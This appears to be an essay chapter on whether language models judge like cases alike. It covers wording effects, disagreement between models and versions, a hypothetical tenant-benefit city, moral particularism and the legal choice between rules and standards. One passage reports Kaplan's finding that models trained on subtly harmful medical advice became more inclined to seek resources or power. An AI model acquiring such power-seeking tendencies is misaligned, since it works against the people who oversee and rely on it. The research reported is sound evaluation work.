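Asking a model the same question many times does little to reduce the effect of wording, because repetition averages out only chance. Suppose that chance contributes a variance of 4 to a model's rating of an act and wording contributes 16. Averaging a hundred runs on one wording reduces the variance from chance to 0.04 but leaves the variance from wording at 16. Averaging one run on each of ten wordings divides both by ten, leaving a total of 2. Wording also contributed far more than chance to the variation in Huang's ratings. With four or five runs for each version, chance typically accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation between versions.

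Averaging the answers cancels the effects of different wordings only if those effects are unrelated. If all ten questions ask whether the model approves, a tendency to answer "no" will lower every answer, and therefore the average. The questions need to be balanced, so that "yes" endorses the act in half of them and each option comes first equally often. Huang's z is the simplest case of such an average.

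Averaging over wordings cannot settle a case in which the model is almost evenly divided. If the average is 51 percent in favour, another equally good set of wordings might give 49 percent. An institution could send such cases to a person. Disagreement between runs is only a weak warning sign. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated that the risk of a flip was roughly twice as high for posts on which a model's answers varied a good deal between runs, but still 15 to 25 percent for posts on which they barely varied. Trying several wordings and looking for a split would be a more direct test.

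Extended reasoning helps unevenly. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's average b from −0.91 to about −0.21. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the bias towards a position but not the bias towards a word. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when asked in different ways.

Letting a model answer in its own words avoids the pull of "yes", "no" and the printed options, but the prompt apparently has to demand a decision explicitly. Huang's prompts required the models to choose a course of action, and they did so in nearly all their answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave no instructions, and about a fifth of the answers contained no verdict.

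With these remedies, an institution could probably make a model much steadier than it appears from a single prompt, at least when the variation comes from the question. Premise 3 is strongest there. Variation in how the cases are described is harder to remedy. One applicant may write her own story while a lawyer writes another's in the third person. The institution could rewrite every story in one form, or average the verdicts over several retellings, but whoever prepares the retellings has to decide which details are mere wording. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts, the narrator had received a gaming chair from "my ex". The third-person version called him "their partner", and whether a couple are still together may well affect who should keep the chair.

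## Moral disagreement between models and between versions of one model

Agencies in neighboring towns may use models from different companies, and either company may later replace its model. If the models disagree, people whose cases are alike can get different verdicts because of where or when an official handled them, even if each agency puts every case to its model in the same form.

### Different makers, same cases

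In 2023 Nino Scherrer and colleagues surveyed language models on 1,367 moral scenarios. According to MINT's review *Language Model Moral Competence*, most models chose the commonsense action when the answer was clear and showed uncertainty when it was not. Later researchers have found a similar divide between easy and contested cases.

The five models in Madur's experiment came from five companies. Without extended reasoning, all five gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. A four-to-one split leaves six agreeing pairs and a three-to-two split leaves four, so about 15 of these scenarios had a single dissenter and about six split three to two. Over all 100 scenarios, pairs of models agreed about 90 percent of the time.

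Agreement on the 21 disputed scenarios, which Madur calls close to chance, is low partly because those scenarios were selected for disagreement. Five tossed coins that did not all land the same way would average 4.7 agreeing pairs out of ten. The disputed scenarios include pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, and harmless acts that break a taboo, which people also dispute. The models may have agreed on some of the easy scenarios because they had read the standard answers in training. With extended reasoning, agreement on the disputed scenarios rose to 6.7 pairs, but Madur made enough comparisons that the increase could be chance. Extended reasoning also led a single model to dissent in four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous.

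Models disagree more about everyday quarrels. MINT describes a 2025 study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79.2 percent of them, while Claude Haiku found the narrator not at fault in 86.9 percent, so the two must have contradicted each other on at least 66 percent. Among the four newer models in the researchers' 2026 study, Qwen2.5 agreed least with the rest. It scored between 0.32 and 0.44 with each of the others, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

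When rewriting a post changed at least one model's verdict, agreement among the four models rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points. This suggests that many of these changes bring an outlier into line with the others. A vote among several models might therefore be steadier than any one of them, though it cannot correct mistakes the models share. MINT reports that the seven models in the 2025 study together came close to the human consensus.

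In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, each matched the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89 percent of cases, and they matched one another even more closely. But the models and the annotators often cited different moral grounds. Two judges who reach the same verdict for different reasons may disagree about the next case. If one condemns a broken promise because it hurt someone and the other because it was dishonest, they will probably disagree about a broken promise that hurt nobody.

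### Six moral profiles

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V-3 in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, a paper for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each model rated how wrong 90 briefly described acts were, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Each act violated one of these six foundations.

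All six models rated violations of care and fairness as worse than violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Their average severity ratings ranged from 2.10 for Gemini to 2.69 for DeepSeek, a difference that corresponds to level noise among human judges.

Oliver and colleagues measured test–retest reliability by giving each model the 90 descriptions five times, in a different order each time. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the descriptions rather than from a model changing its rating of the same one. It was 0.51 for Gemini and between 0.69 and 0.77 for the other five models. A second measure of consistency ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, but it applies to the average of five ratings. The lower figures apply when someone asks a model only once.

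Reliability was usually lowest for loyalty and authority. Gemini scored only 0.05 on loyalty, perhaps because it rated those descriptions erratically or because it rated them all about the same, which would leave little real variation for the measure to detect. Oliver and colleagues say they set the temperature to zero, but the public chat websites they used do not normally offer that setting, so some of the variation may have come from random sampling.

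All five rounds took place within five hours, so they show how steady each model was that day but not what an update would do.

### What an update changes

Few studies have compared the moral judgments of successive versions of one model. One of the most detailed, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), tested 52 models on cases in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. When the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash spared the pedestrians about 15 percent of the time, and the next version about 85 percent. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who obeyed the traffic signals, but the June version was almost indifferent to this. GPT-4 barely changed between March 2023 and January 2024.

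Ahmad and Takemoto also used nine such comparisons to calculate the distance between each model's preferences and those of the people who had taken the same test. A distance of zero would mean identical preferences.

| Update | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 1.6 |
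| Gemma 1.1 2B to Gemma 2 2B | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Updates moved some models towards human preferences and others away from them. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more consistent trend, with each major company's more capable models deviating further from human judgments, but its sample was small. Neither result shows which models judged better, since the average human judgment can be wrong.

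The size of the Gemini shift is also uncertain. Ahmad and Takemoto asked models to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg later replaced these labels with letters, the models often reversed their choices. An update that changed which label a model prefers could therefore look like a change in its moral preferences.

Scores on other kinds of test also seem not to carry over from one release to the next. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of each of four families of small open models on truthfulness, social bias and the handling of toxic or sensitive material. Scores moved by an average of 8 points per release, compared with about 2 points expected from chance, and nearly half the changes were for the worse. These figures probably understate how many individual answers changed, because a model that corrects ten answers and gets ten others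 newly wrong keeps the same score.

A model's answers can also change while its name stays the same. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. On 5 March 2026 it answered yes to 30 percent of 1,000 requests. Nine days later it answered yes to 14 percent of 100 requests with the same wording. The gap is too large to be chance, and Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in the systems that run the model. The verdict may not have changed much, because on the second date the model gave no clear answer 69 percent of the time. When he described the scenario in full or asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, it answered yes almost every time.

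Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites two further studies of change over time. One traced moral values across released versions of 14 models. The other tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had stayed the same.

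### Judged in March, judged in April

Suppose a city uses a language model to decide whether tenants who miss the deadline for renewing their housing benefit had a good reason. Ana misses it in March because she is at the hospital with her dying father. The model rejects her excuse, and she loses two months of benefit. At the end of March the supplier releases a new version, trained mainly to write better code. In April, though the city's rule and its officials' views are unchanged, Ben misses the deadline for the same reason and the new version accepts his excuse.

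Two versions of a model can reach opposite verdicts on a close case even if they differ only slightly, just as a single version can reverse its verdict when only the wording of the case changes.

If only one verdict is right, the city has either wronged Ana or given Ben something he was not entitled to. If both are reasonable, Ana still has the same complaint against the city that Hale had against his judge, because when the software was updated has no bearing on whether sitting with a dying parent is a good excuse.

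The city might answer that the new version is better overall. Suppose that the old version decided 80 of every 100 cases correctly and the new one decides 90 correctly. The new version must change at least ten verdicts, and it could change as many as 30 by correcting all 20 of the old mistakes and making ten new ones. The gain in accuracy therefore does not determine how many people like Ana and Ben there will be. But there must be some, because a yes-or-no judge can improve only by changing some of its verdicts.

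### Freezing, re-judging and publishing

If the city refused the update, Ana and Ben would both lose their benefit, and so would everyone after them with the same excuse. If the old version was wrong, the city would be treating them all equally by repeating the mistake.

Freezing a version is also difficult. Suppliers retire old versions, as OpenAI did with o1-mini, and Himmelreich found that a date-stamped version can behave differently within days. A city that ran an open model on its own computers would avoid both problems, but it would have to maintain the system and still change it when the law changed.

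Alternatively, the city could adopt the new version and re-judge old cases. If it had 1,000 of them and the rates above held, 200 verdicts would change, with 150 corrections and 50 new mistakes. Replacing all the old verdicts automatically would wrong those 50 people, so officials would have to read the 200 files.

Some verdicts would change even without an update. Huang gave Claude models the same prompts again after two to four weeks and got the same answer 97.5 to 98.8 percent of the time. A GPT model asked again after a few days gave the same answer 85.6 percent of the time. At those rates, 12 to 144 of the 1,000 verdicts would change anyway. Kaplan recommends measuring this rate first by comparing two sets of answers from an unchanged model.

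The city might review only refusals. Ana would then get her money and nobody would lose a benefit they had been counting on, but the city would keep paying people whose claims the old version should have refused. It would also have to repeat the review after every update.

The city could also publish a record of changes. Fan and colleagues recommend that a model's documentation state its exact version and the date of each test, and that users test each materially new release. Himmelreich advises researchers to save the code that OpenAI returns with each answer, which identifies the system that produced it, though he had not done so himself. A city that kept such records could at least tell Ana that she and Ben had faced different versions.

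It also matters what the city tests for the record. Kaplan trained two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice and found that they became more likely to seek resources or power for themselves, which has nothing to do with medicine. In a preliminary run, an average over seven traits did not reveal the change. After one of the models was trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful, the share of its answers that declined opportunities to gain resources or power fell by 30 percentage points with reasoning off, but by only 1 point with reasoning on. A record that gave a single overall score, or covered only one reasoning setting, could have missed the change.

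### When a court overrules itself

Courts have long had to choose between keeping a rule and improving it. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, they generally follow their own earlier decisions, or precedents, partly so that similar cases get similar verdicts in different years. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important for a rule to be settled than to be settled correctly. But courts sometimes overrule a precedent, and then they have to decide what happens to people they judged under the old rule.

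In 1963 the Supreme Court held that a state must provide a lawyer for anyone who faces a serious criminal charge and cannot afford one. It let prisoners use the new rule to challenge old convictions. The city would be doing something similar if it re-judged its old cases.

In 2007 a Louisiana jury convicted Thedrick Edwards although at least one juror voted to acquit him on every count. The state then allowed convictions by split juries. In 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that convictions for serious crimes require a unanimous jury. In 2021 it decided that prisoners like Edwards, whose ordinary appeals had ended before the change, could not use the new rule to reopen their convictions in federal court. Edwards was in Ana's position, while a defendant with the same split jury whose appeal was still pending when the rule changed was in Ben's.

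One reason to leave old convictions alone is that witnesses die and memories fade, which makes retrials difficult. This reason is much weaker for a machine judge, which can reread the same file in seconds. The city would still have to pay officials to check the changed verdicts, and it could not always undo the harm from the earlier ones. For example, if Ana's landlord had evicted her in May, a payment in June would not give her back her home.

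A court also usually overrules one rule at a time, after hearing argument from both sides, and publishes its reasons. The US Supreme Court generally asks for some justification beyond its belief that the precedent was wrong. The supplier that updated the city's model did none of this. The update was more like replacing all the judges at once with new ones who have never read the old judgments. The supplier wanted the model to write better code, and the change in how the model treats tenants was a side effect.

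The city could include the old version's verdicts on similar cases in the new version's prompt, and tell it to follow them unless it can state a good reason not to. That would carry some of the old mistakes forward, as precedent does in court. City officials would also have to decide which reasons were good enough, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any verdict.

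## The particularist objection to moral rules

The city that rejected Ana's excuse and accepted Ben's could try to prevent such differences by listing the acceptable excuses for missing the deadline in a rule that every version of the model would have to apply. A moral particularist would expect the list to fail eventually, because she thinks no finite list of features can settle in advance which cases are alike.

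Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues in *Ethics without principles* (2004) that moral judgment does not depend on principles. He distinguishes two kinds of principle. Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain kind is wrong, whatever its merits. Under a contributory principle, a certain feature always counts against an act, or always in its favour, but other features may outweigh it. Suppose a man breaks a lunch date to help the victim of a car crash. If "don't break promises" is an absolute principle, he acted wrongly. If it is contributory, he may have acted rightly, although the broken promise still counts against what he did.

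Dancy argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that a morality with several absolute principles has no room for real moral conflict, because when two of them clash in a single case, one must be false. Contributory principles are harder to dismiss.

### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's main argument against moral rules rests on holism, the view that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against the act, in another. He thinks this is true of all reasons, including reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

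In one of his moral examples, a friend lends you a book, which gives you a reason to return it to him. Then you learn that he stole it from the library. The fact that he lent it to you now seems to give you no reason to return it to him. In the case of the broken lunch date, the promise still mattered and the man owes his friend an explanation, but you owe the thief no apology for taking the book back to the library.

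Giving someone pleasure usually counts in an act's favour. But suppose that two torturers inflict the same injuries, and one is bored while the other enjoys himself. If pleasure always counted in an act's favour, the second torture would be slightly better than the first, but most people think it is worse.

The main opposing view comes from W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that certain "prima facie duties", such as keeping promises, being just and not harming people, always count but can be outweighed. A follower of Ross can answer that the duty to return a borrowed book derives from more basic duties, and that only the basic ones have to count the same way everywhere. He can also treat the torturer's delight in pain as a separate feature. If the pleasure counts one point for the act and the delight in pain counts five against it, the enjoyed torture is four points worse than the same torture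 without enjoyment. In his TLS review of Dancy's book, Christoph Fehige raises the same possibility for punishment. The value of punishing a murderer may outweigh the badness of his pain, or the murder may have made his pain good, and Fehige wonders whether the two descriptions can be translated into each other. If they can, a judge who only has to reach a verdict need not choose between them.

Dancy also attacks the basic duties. Promising to break one's next three promises hardly seems to give one a reason to break them. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that does not make it any better. He asks how anyone could learn from one case that a feature will count the same way in all others. The usual answer is that a feature matters in a particular case if it would decide the issue were it the only relevant feature. Dancy compares this to measuring a footballer's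 contribution by asking how the match would have gone if he had been alone on the field.

*Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's book, raises the objection that causing suffering to a non-rational being always seems to count against an act. The exception for deserved punishment does not apply, because an animal cannot deserve its pain. Dancy can accept that a few features always count the same way, since he denies only that moral thought depends on there being enough of them.

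### A formula that allows for holism

Moral rules may exist even if holism is true. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued this at length, and they set out the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Suppose that only pleasure without malice is good. Then pleasure counts in some cases and not in others, as holism requires, but a short principle covers them all.

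Arithmetic makes the point too. Let P be 1 if an act gives the person who does it pleasure and 0 if it does not, let C be 1 if the act is cruel and 0 if it is not, and score the act as

2P − 10C − 5PC

A formula can score acts as 2P − 10C − 5PC, where P is 1 if the act is done with pleasure, C is 1 if it is cruel, and each is otherwise 0. A harmless pleasure then scores 2, a cruel act done without pleasure −10, and a cruel act done with pleasure −13. The same formula thus adds 2 points for pleasure in a harmless act and subtracts 3 for pleasure in a cruel one. This is compatible with holism, the view that a feature can count in favor of one act and against another. The formulas that beat the psychologists in Yu and Kuncel's hiring study conflict with holism because they had no term like PC, so each quality counted in the same direction for every candidate.

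The number of extra terms grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million ways altogether. In a small example from Dancy, a promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by force, and he sees no obvious place where the list of conditions must stop. He also thinks the conditions play a different role from the reason, since the absence of force only allows the promise to count and does not itself favor keeping it. This distinction matters for a theory of reasons, but much less for a machine, which only has to produce the right score.

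Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is, and that a principle would not be accidental if goodness simply were pleasure without malice. They also argue that a wise person could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of features and exceptions worked in regular ways. Critics object that people gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that even a wise person may misjudge a completely unfamiliar case.

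Particularists therefore need more than holism. According to Berker's *Particular Reasons*, they hold that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the moral truths. Berker thinks that if no finite function leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict, it becomes hard to explain what it means for one of those reasons to count in favour of anything.

### Whether moral concepts have a shape

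John McDowell gave particularists a different argument, although he does not usually call himself one. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), he wrote that people who know what to do know it "by being a certain kind of person", one who sees situations in a distinctive way, and not by applying universal principles. In a 1981 essay, he explained why such principles might be unavailable. Suppose someone lists every act that people have rightly called cruel and describes each one without moral terms. McDowell thought that nothing in these descriptions need group just these acts together. Someone who had memorised the whole list might still not know whether to call the next act cruel. Philosophers call a concept with this property shapeless.

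Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, uses filial piety to illustrate the idea that moral concepts are shapeless. A Chinese observer may see piety in an elderly man who dances in colourful costume before his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they are pious. If moral concepts are like this, a list of plain facts cannot settle which cases are alike, because seeing the likeness requires sharing the outlook. But Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain the appearance of shapelessness. If so, the difficulty would not be peculiar to morality.

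Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the best-known argument against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how moral verdicts depend on plain facts. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, then return to our first verdict when we learn that many more people died as a result. People also learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that learners pick up a pattern, however complicated, in the plain features of the examples. The pattern need not be one property that every example shares. Games, for instance, may have no single feature in common, but every game has at least one feature from a certain set.

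Tsu collects several replies. Nobody has stated the pattern for a concept like "game", and if it is too complicated to state, it is unclear how people learn it. Experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggest that people learn the features of typical examples, which would explain why they recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. People reason with defaults, assuming that a bird flies until they hear that it is a penguin. They also use the word "jade" consistently for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry.

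These replies show that a learner may not need any feature common to all the cases. They are weaker objections to the broader claim that a learnable concept follows some regularity. Classifying birds by how closely they resemble a robin also follows a regularity, and a computer could apply it. But people may be able to learn a regularity that nobody can write down, and a judge who applies written rules could not use it.

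### What the objection hits

The particularist objection applies to any list of relevant facts drawn up in advance, including the distance function in Dwork's formula. Particularists don't dispute premise 1 of the argument for the machine, because they accept that moral features supervene on non-moral ones.

Suppose a city decides claims from tenants who missed a deadline by a rule that uses ten yes-or-no facts about each tenant. The rule can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of claim, and it treats all claims of one kind alike. If an eleventh fact matters in some cases, the rule will always give the same verdict to claims that differ only in that fact, even when they should be decided differently. The city can add the eleventh fact to the rule, but a particularist will expect the longer list to omit another fact that matters.

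How bad this is depends on how often the missing facts would change the right verdict. If they would do so in two claims out of 100, and officials without a rule would get ten wrong through inattention and disagreement, the city should probably keep the rule. Dancy's argument is about whether morality depends on principles, and it includes no estimate of how often a good list would fail.

The argument also does not rule out machines as such. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, points out that particularism has to be more than the view that moral decisions should not be mechanical. Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules.

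### Jack, Jill and the neural network

Language models are very large neural networks, which are programs made up of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Marcello Guarini, a Canadian philosopher, tested Dancy's suggestion on much smaller networks in a series of experiments, including those in a well-known 2006 paper. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early Guarini network that learned from 22 simple cases. For example, Jack killing Jill counted as permissible if innocent lives were saved, but not if Jack made a lot of money. Guarini's early conclusion was that particularists have some legitimate insights but may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principle.

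Guarini later built a larger network, the Moral Case Classifier, which he trained on 59 cases and tested on 267 others. The network took in each case one phrase at a time. Jack or Jill either killed the other or allowed the other to die, and further phrases gave motives and consequences, of which there were 14 in all. Some cases followed Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini trained the network to accept letting someone die to escape an imposed burden but to reject killing for the same purpose. It correctly classified all 33 test cases of each type.

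Guarini then asked how the network had learned to judge cases. It might have learned the combination of killing and escaping a burden as a single unit, or learned separately which way each one counts. The network rejected the bare case "Jack kills Jill", which was not in its training data. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless signal and kept the escape from a burden, the network accepted the case. So killing seemed to count against an act and escaping a burden in its favour, with killing outweighing the escape when both were present.

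The network's internal representations supported the same conclusion. It represented each case by 24 numbers, one for each of its internal units. Features such as killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally moved a case's representation towards the forbidden group, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permitted group. One case, a killing to escape a burden, lay closer to the permitted group on a measure that accounts for each group's spread, although the network classified it as forbidden. Guarini concluded that the network had acquired something like Ross's duties, in a weak form that fixes a feature's direction but lets its strength vary.

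This experiment cannot show whether morality is holistic, because Guarini chose the verdicts. A network trained on cases in which killing always counts against an act will learn that pattern. If he had included cases in which a torturer's enjoyment made the act worse, a network of this type could also have learned that pleasure sometimes counts against an act, since its internal units allow the effect of one phrase to depend on others. Still, the result is awkward for Dancy's suggestion, because the network ended up with something resembling principles without being given any.

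Guarini's view lies between the two camps. He thinks planning a killing makes it worse in a bank robbery but may make it less bad in a war of self-defence, where planning keeps the killing from getting out of hand. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he calls a standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with. If the list of conditions under which a feature counts the same way morally is surveyable, people have a usable principle. If the list is too long, a true principle may exist but can't guide anyone.

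Guarini argues that the equations a trained neural network runs on are not moral rules, in reply to the objection that the network, as a finite procedure, seems to be what particularists say cannot capture morality. A particularist could add that a complete table of the network's verdicts would not explain any of them. Particularists and their opponents already refuse, for a similar reason, to call the bare link between facts and verdicts a principle. This may not reassure more radical particularists. The abstract of a talk at IPM, a research institute in Tehran, argues that radical particularism is a problem for systems that learn from examples as well as for systems that follow programmed rules. However, anyone who doubts that a finite network could get every case right should have the same doubt about a human brain.

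A language model is trained on far more examples than Guarini's networks were, and it takes as input a whole description of a case instead of a few fixed phrases. The objection to written rules therefore does not apply to it directly. But any word in the description can affect its judgment, including words that should not matter.

### Context or noise?

A judge who is sensitive to context and a judge whose verdicts vary at random will both sometimes decide differently in cases that look alike. If there is a rule, an observer can try to tell the two judges apart by checking whether the cases differ in a feature that the rule mentions. Without a rule, the observer needs another way to distinguish them.

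If a model's verdict changes between two runs on the same text, a particularist can call that noise. Flip rates, which measure how often a verdict changes when a case is reworded, are harder for particularists to accept. They depend on a list of changes that should not matter, and particularists won't guarantee that any such list holds in every case. For example, a remark about the weather is usually irrelevant, but it matters if the question is whether a father was wrong to leave his child waiting outside.

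One could ask the judge to justify the different verdicts. According to Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, everyone agrees that two cases that get different verdicts must differ in some relevant way. A generalist may require a principle that separates them, while a particularist may require only a reason. Some would even let the judge claim that a difference exists without knowing what it is. This is too lenient to be useful, because a noisy judge could always claim a difference, just as the judge of the two bicycle thefts could cite the day of the week. Dancy concedes a related worry, that people who make exceptions for themselves can always find some difference between their own act and a plain duty.

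Requiring a reason is stricter, but the reason is hard to check. Suppose an official refuses one tenant because he could have phoned, then excuses another who also could have. A generalist would call this inconsistent. The official may answer that phoning mattered in the first case and not in the second. Dancy accepts that she then owes an explanation, perhaps that the second tenant's father was dying. If she refused a third tenant in the same position, she can look for another difference. Guarini's network avoids this problem only because it cannot offer reasons to anyone, as Guarini (2013) notes in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*.

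Experiments are more informative than explanations here. Guarini's early work considered using contrast cases to test and revise verdicts, and the city could use pairs of cases that differ in a single feature. Suppose a tenant sat with his dying father, and the model accepts his claim in 90 of 100 runs. When the city changes "father" to "neighbour", the model accepts the claim in 40 of 100. Chance would rarely produce a gap of even 15 points between samples of this size, so the model is responding to the relationship. But if the city changed only the tenant's surname and found the same gap, the model would be responding just as steadily to something that should make no difference. Repeated runs can distinguish a steady response from a random one, but they cannot show that the response is justified.

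Dancy allows that pain may be bad by default, so that only the cases where it is not bad need explaining. The city could record the usual effect of each feature and have officials read only the claims in which the model departed from it. They would find some mistakes this way, but would miss those in which the model wrongly gave a feature its usual effect.

In the case of the tenant with the dying neighbour, the city would see a consistent difference in verdicts but have no rule about neighbours. Some officials may think a neighbour without family deserves the same company as a father, and others may think only relatives should count. To decide whether the difference reflects something important or a prejudice, the officials have to judge for themselves how much the relationship matters, which is part of what they were relying on the model for.

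## Rules, standards and the price of uniformity

Particularists expect every list of relevant facts to leave something out. Many lawyers agree, but they ask whether following an incomplete list leads to more mistakes than letting people decide without one. They usually discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, makes the verdict depend on a few facts that anyone can check. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves whoever judges the case to work out what it requires.

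Officials will rarely disagree about whether a driver doing 60 broke a speed limit, but they will often disagree about whether the driver broke a law that says "drive reasonably". A government that wants like cases to get the same verdict can therefore write a rule instead of having a machine decide, and lawyers have long studied the drawbacks of doing so.

### Guide dogs and loud customers

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why rules go wrong. A restaurant owner who wants to spare his customers annoyance puts up a "no dogs" sign, because dogs often annoy people. Lawyers call such a rule over-inclusive because it covers cases it should not, such as a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive because it misses cases it should cover, such as a man who shouts into his phone.

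The owner could tell his waiters to ignore the sign whenever a dog is harmless. But they would then be applying "no annoying dogs", and the sign would not affect their decisions. Schauer argued that a rule constrains people only if they sometimes follow it even when doing so defeats its purpose. He thought this could be sensible, for instance when the owner doubts that his waiters can tell a harmless dog from a dangerous one.

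Duncan Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, argued in 1976 that the choice between rules and standards is also political. He linked rules with individualism, the view that people may pursue their own interests within fixed limits, and standards with altruism, the view that they must sometimes give way to others. Suppose a seller notices that a buyer has misread the contract. Under a rule that a signature binds whoever signs, the seller may keep quiet, but under a standard of good faith he probably has to speak up. On Kennedy's view, a demand for uniform verdicts can favour one side of the dispute between individualism and altruism.

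Altruism is only loosely linked to a preference for standards, though. Many altruists would prefer a rule that pays every tenant over 65 the same benefit to a standard such as "deserving", because the rule gives a hostile official no discretion to refuse an eligible tenant.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the police stop 1,000 drivers, and we could score each one from 0 to 100 on how dangerously they drove. Drivers above 50 deserve a fine. A driver exactly at the speed limit gets 50 points for speed, and the drivers' speed points are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Speed alone determines the score for 500 drivers. Another 250 were driving in fog, which adds 16 points, and the last 250 were on an empty, dry road, which subtracts 16.

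Under the speed limit, the verdict depends only on speed. The rule lets off 40 drivers in fog (16 percent of 250) whose speed points were between 34 and 50, although they deserved a fine once the fog is counted. It also fines 40 drivers on the empty road who did not deserve it, so it gets 80 verdicts wrong in total.

If officials instead apply "drive reasonably", they take the fog into account, but each misjudges every driver by 10 points, too high half the time and too low the other half. A misjudgment changes the outcome only if it moves the driver's score across the line. About 100 drivers have true scores between 40 and 50, and the officials wrongly fine half of them. Another 100 score between 50 and 60, and the officials wrongly let off half of those. That makes about 100 mistakes, so the crude rule does better.

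The officials reach ten wrong verdicts for each point by which they misjudge drivers. At 4 points they make 40 mistakes, half as many as the rule, and at 8 points they make 80, the same as the rule. The break-even point is 8 because the facts the rule ignores make no difference for half the drivers and a difference of 16 points for the rest, which averages 8. As long as drivers are spread evenly along the scale, the rule makes fewer mistakes when the officials' random misjudgments are larger on average than the effect of the facts it leaves out.

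The two kinds of mistake also affect people differently. Officials who misjudge by 10 points will give opposite verdicts half the time to two drivers who both scored 45 for identical driving. The speed limit always treats identical driving alike, but it also gives the same verdict to someone doing 49 in fog and someone doing 49 on an empty road. Drivers can avoid an undeserved fine under the rule by slowing down, but they can't avoid an official's bad guess. However, a reckless driver who knows the rule can do 49 in fog without being fined.

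A machine that applied the standard could make fewer mistakes than the rule without being perfect. If it rated every driver 6 points too high, it would wrongly fine 60 drivers and wrongly let off none, compared with the rule's 80 mistakes. However, all 60 mistakes would fall on people who had driven safely enough.

### The cost of deciding in advance

In 1992 Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist at Harvard, argued that the main difference between a rule and a standard is when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, and judges do it for a standard afterwards. Suppose a council spends $50,000 studying a road before it sets a speed limit, then $5 on each driver it fines. If it instead requires people to "drive reasonably", it saves the $50,000 but spends $105 on each driver, because someone has to hear evidence about conditions such as fog. The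 rule becomes cheaper after 500 cases.

Kaplow therefore favoured rules for situations that come up often and standards for rare ones. He also considered the burden on people who want to obey the law, since a driver can read a sign more easily than she can find out what a court will call reasonable.

He denied that rules have to be crude. A speed limit that drops in fog is still a rule, and in the example it would remove 40 of the 80 mistakes. To do better than this rule, officials would have to misjudge drivers by less than 4 points.

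If a language model could weigh all the facts of a case for $7, while enforcing the speed limit still cost $5 per case, the council's study would pay for itself only after 25,000 cases. Cheaper judgment makes standards more attractive, provided that the model's judgments are good and people can find out in advance what they will be.

### A grid for federal judges

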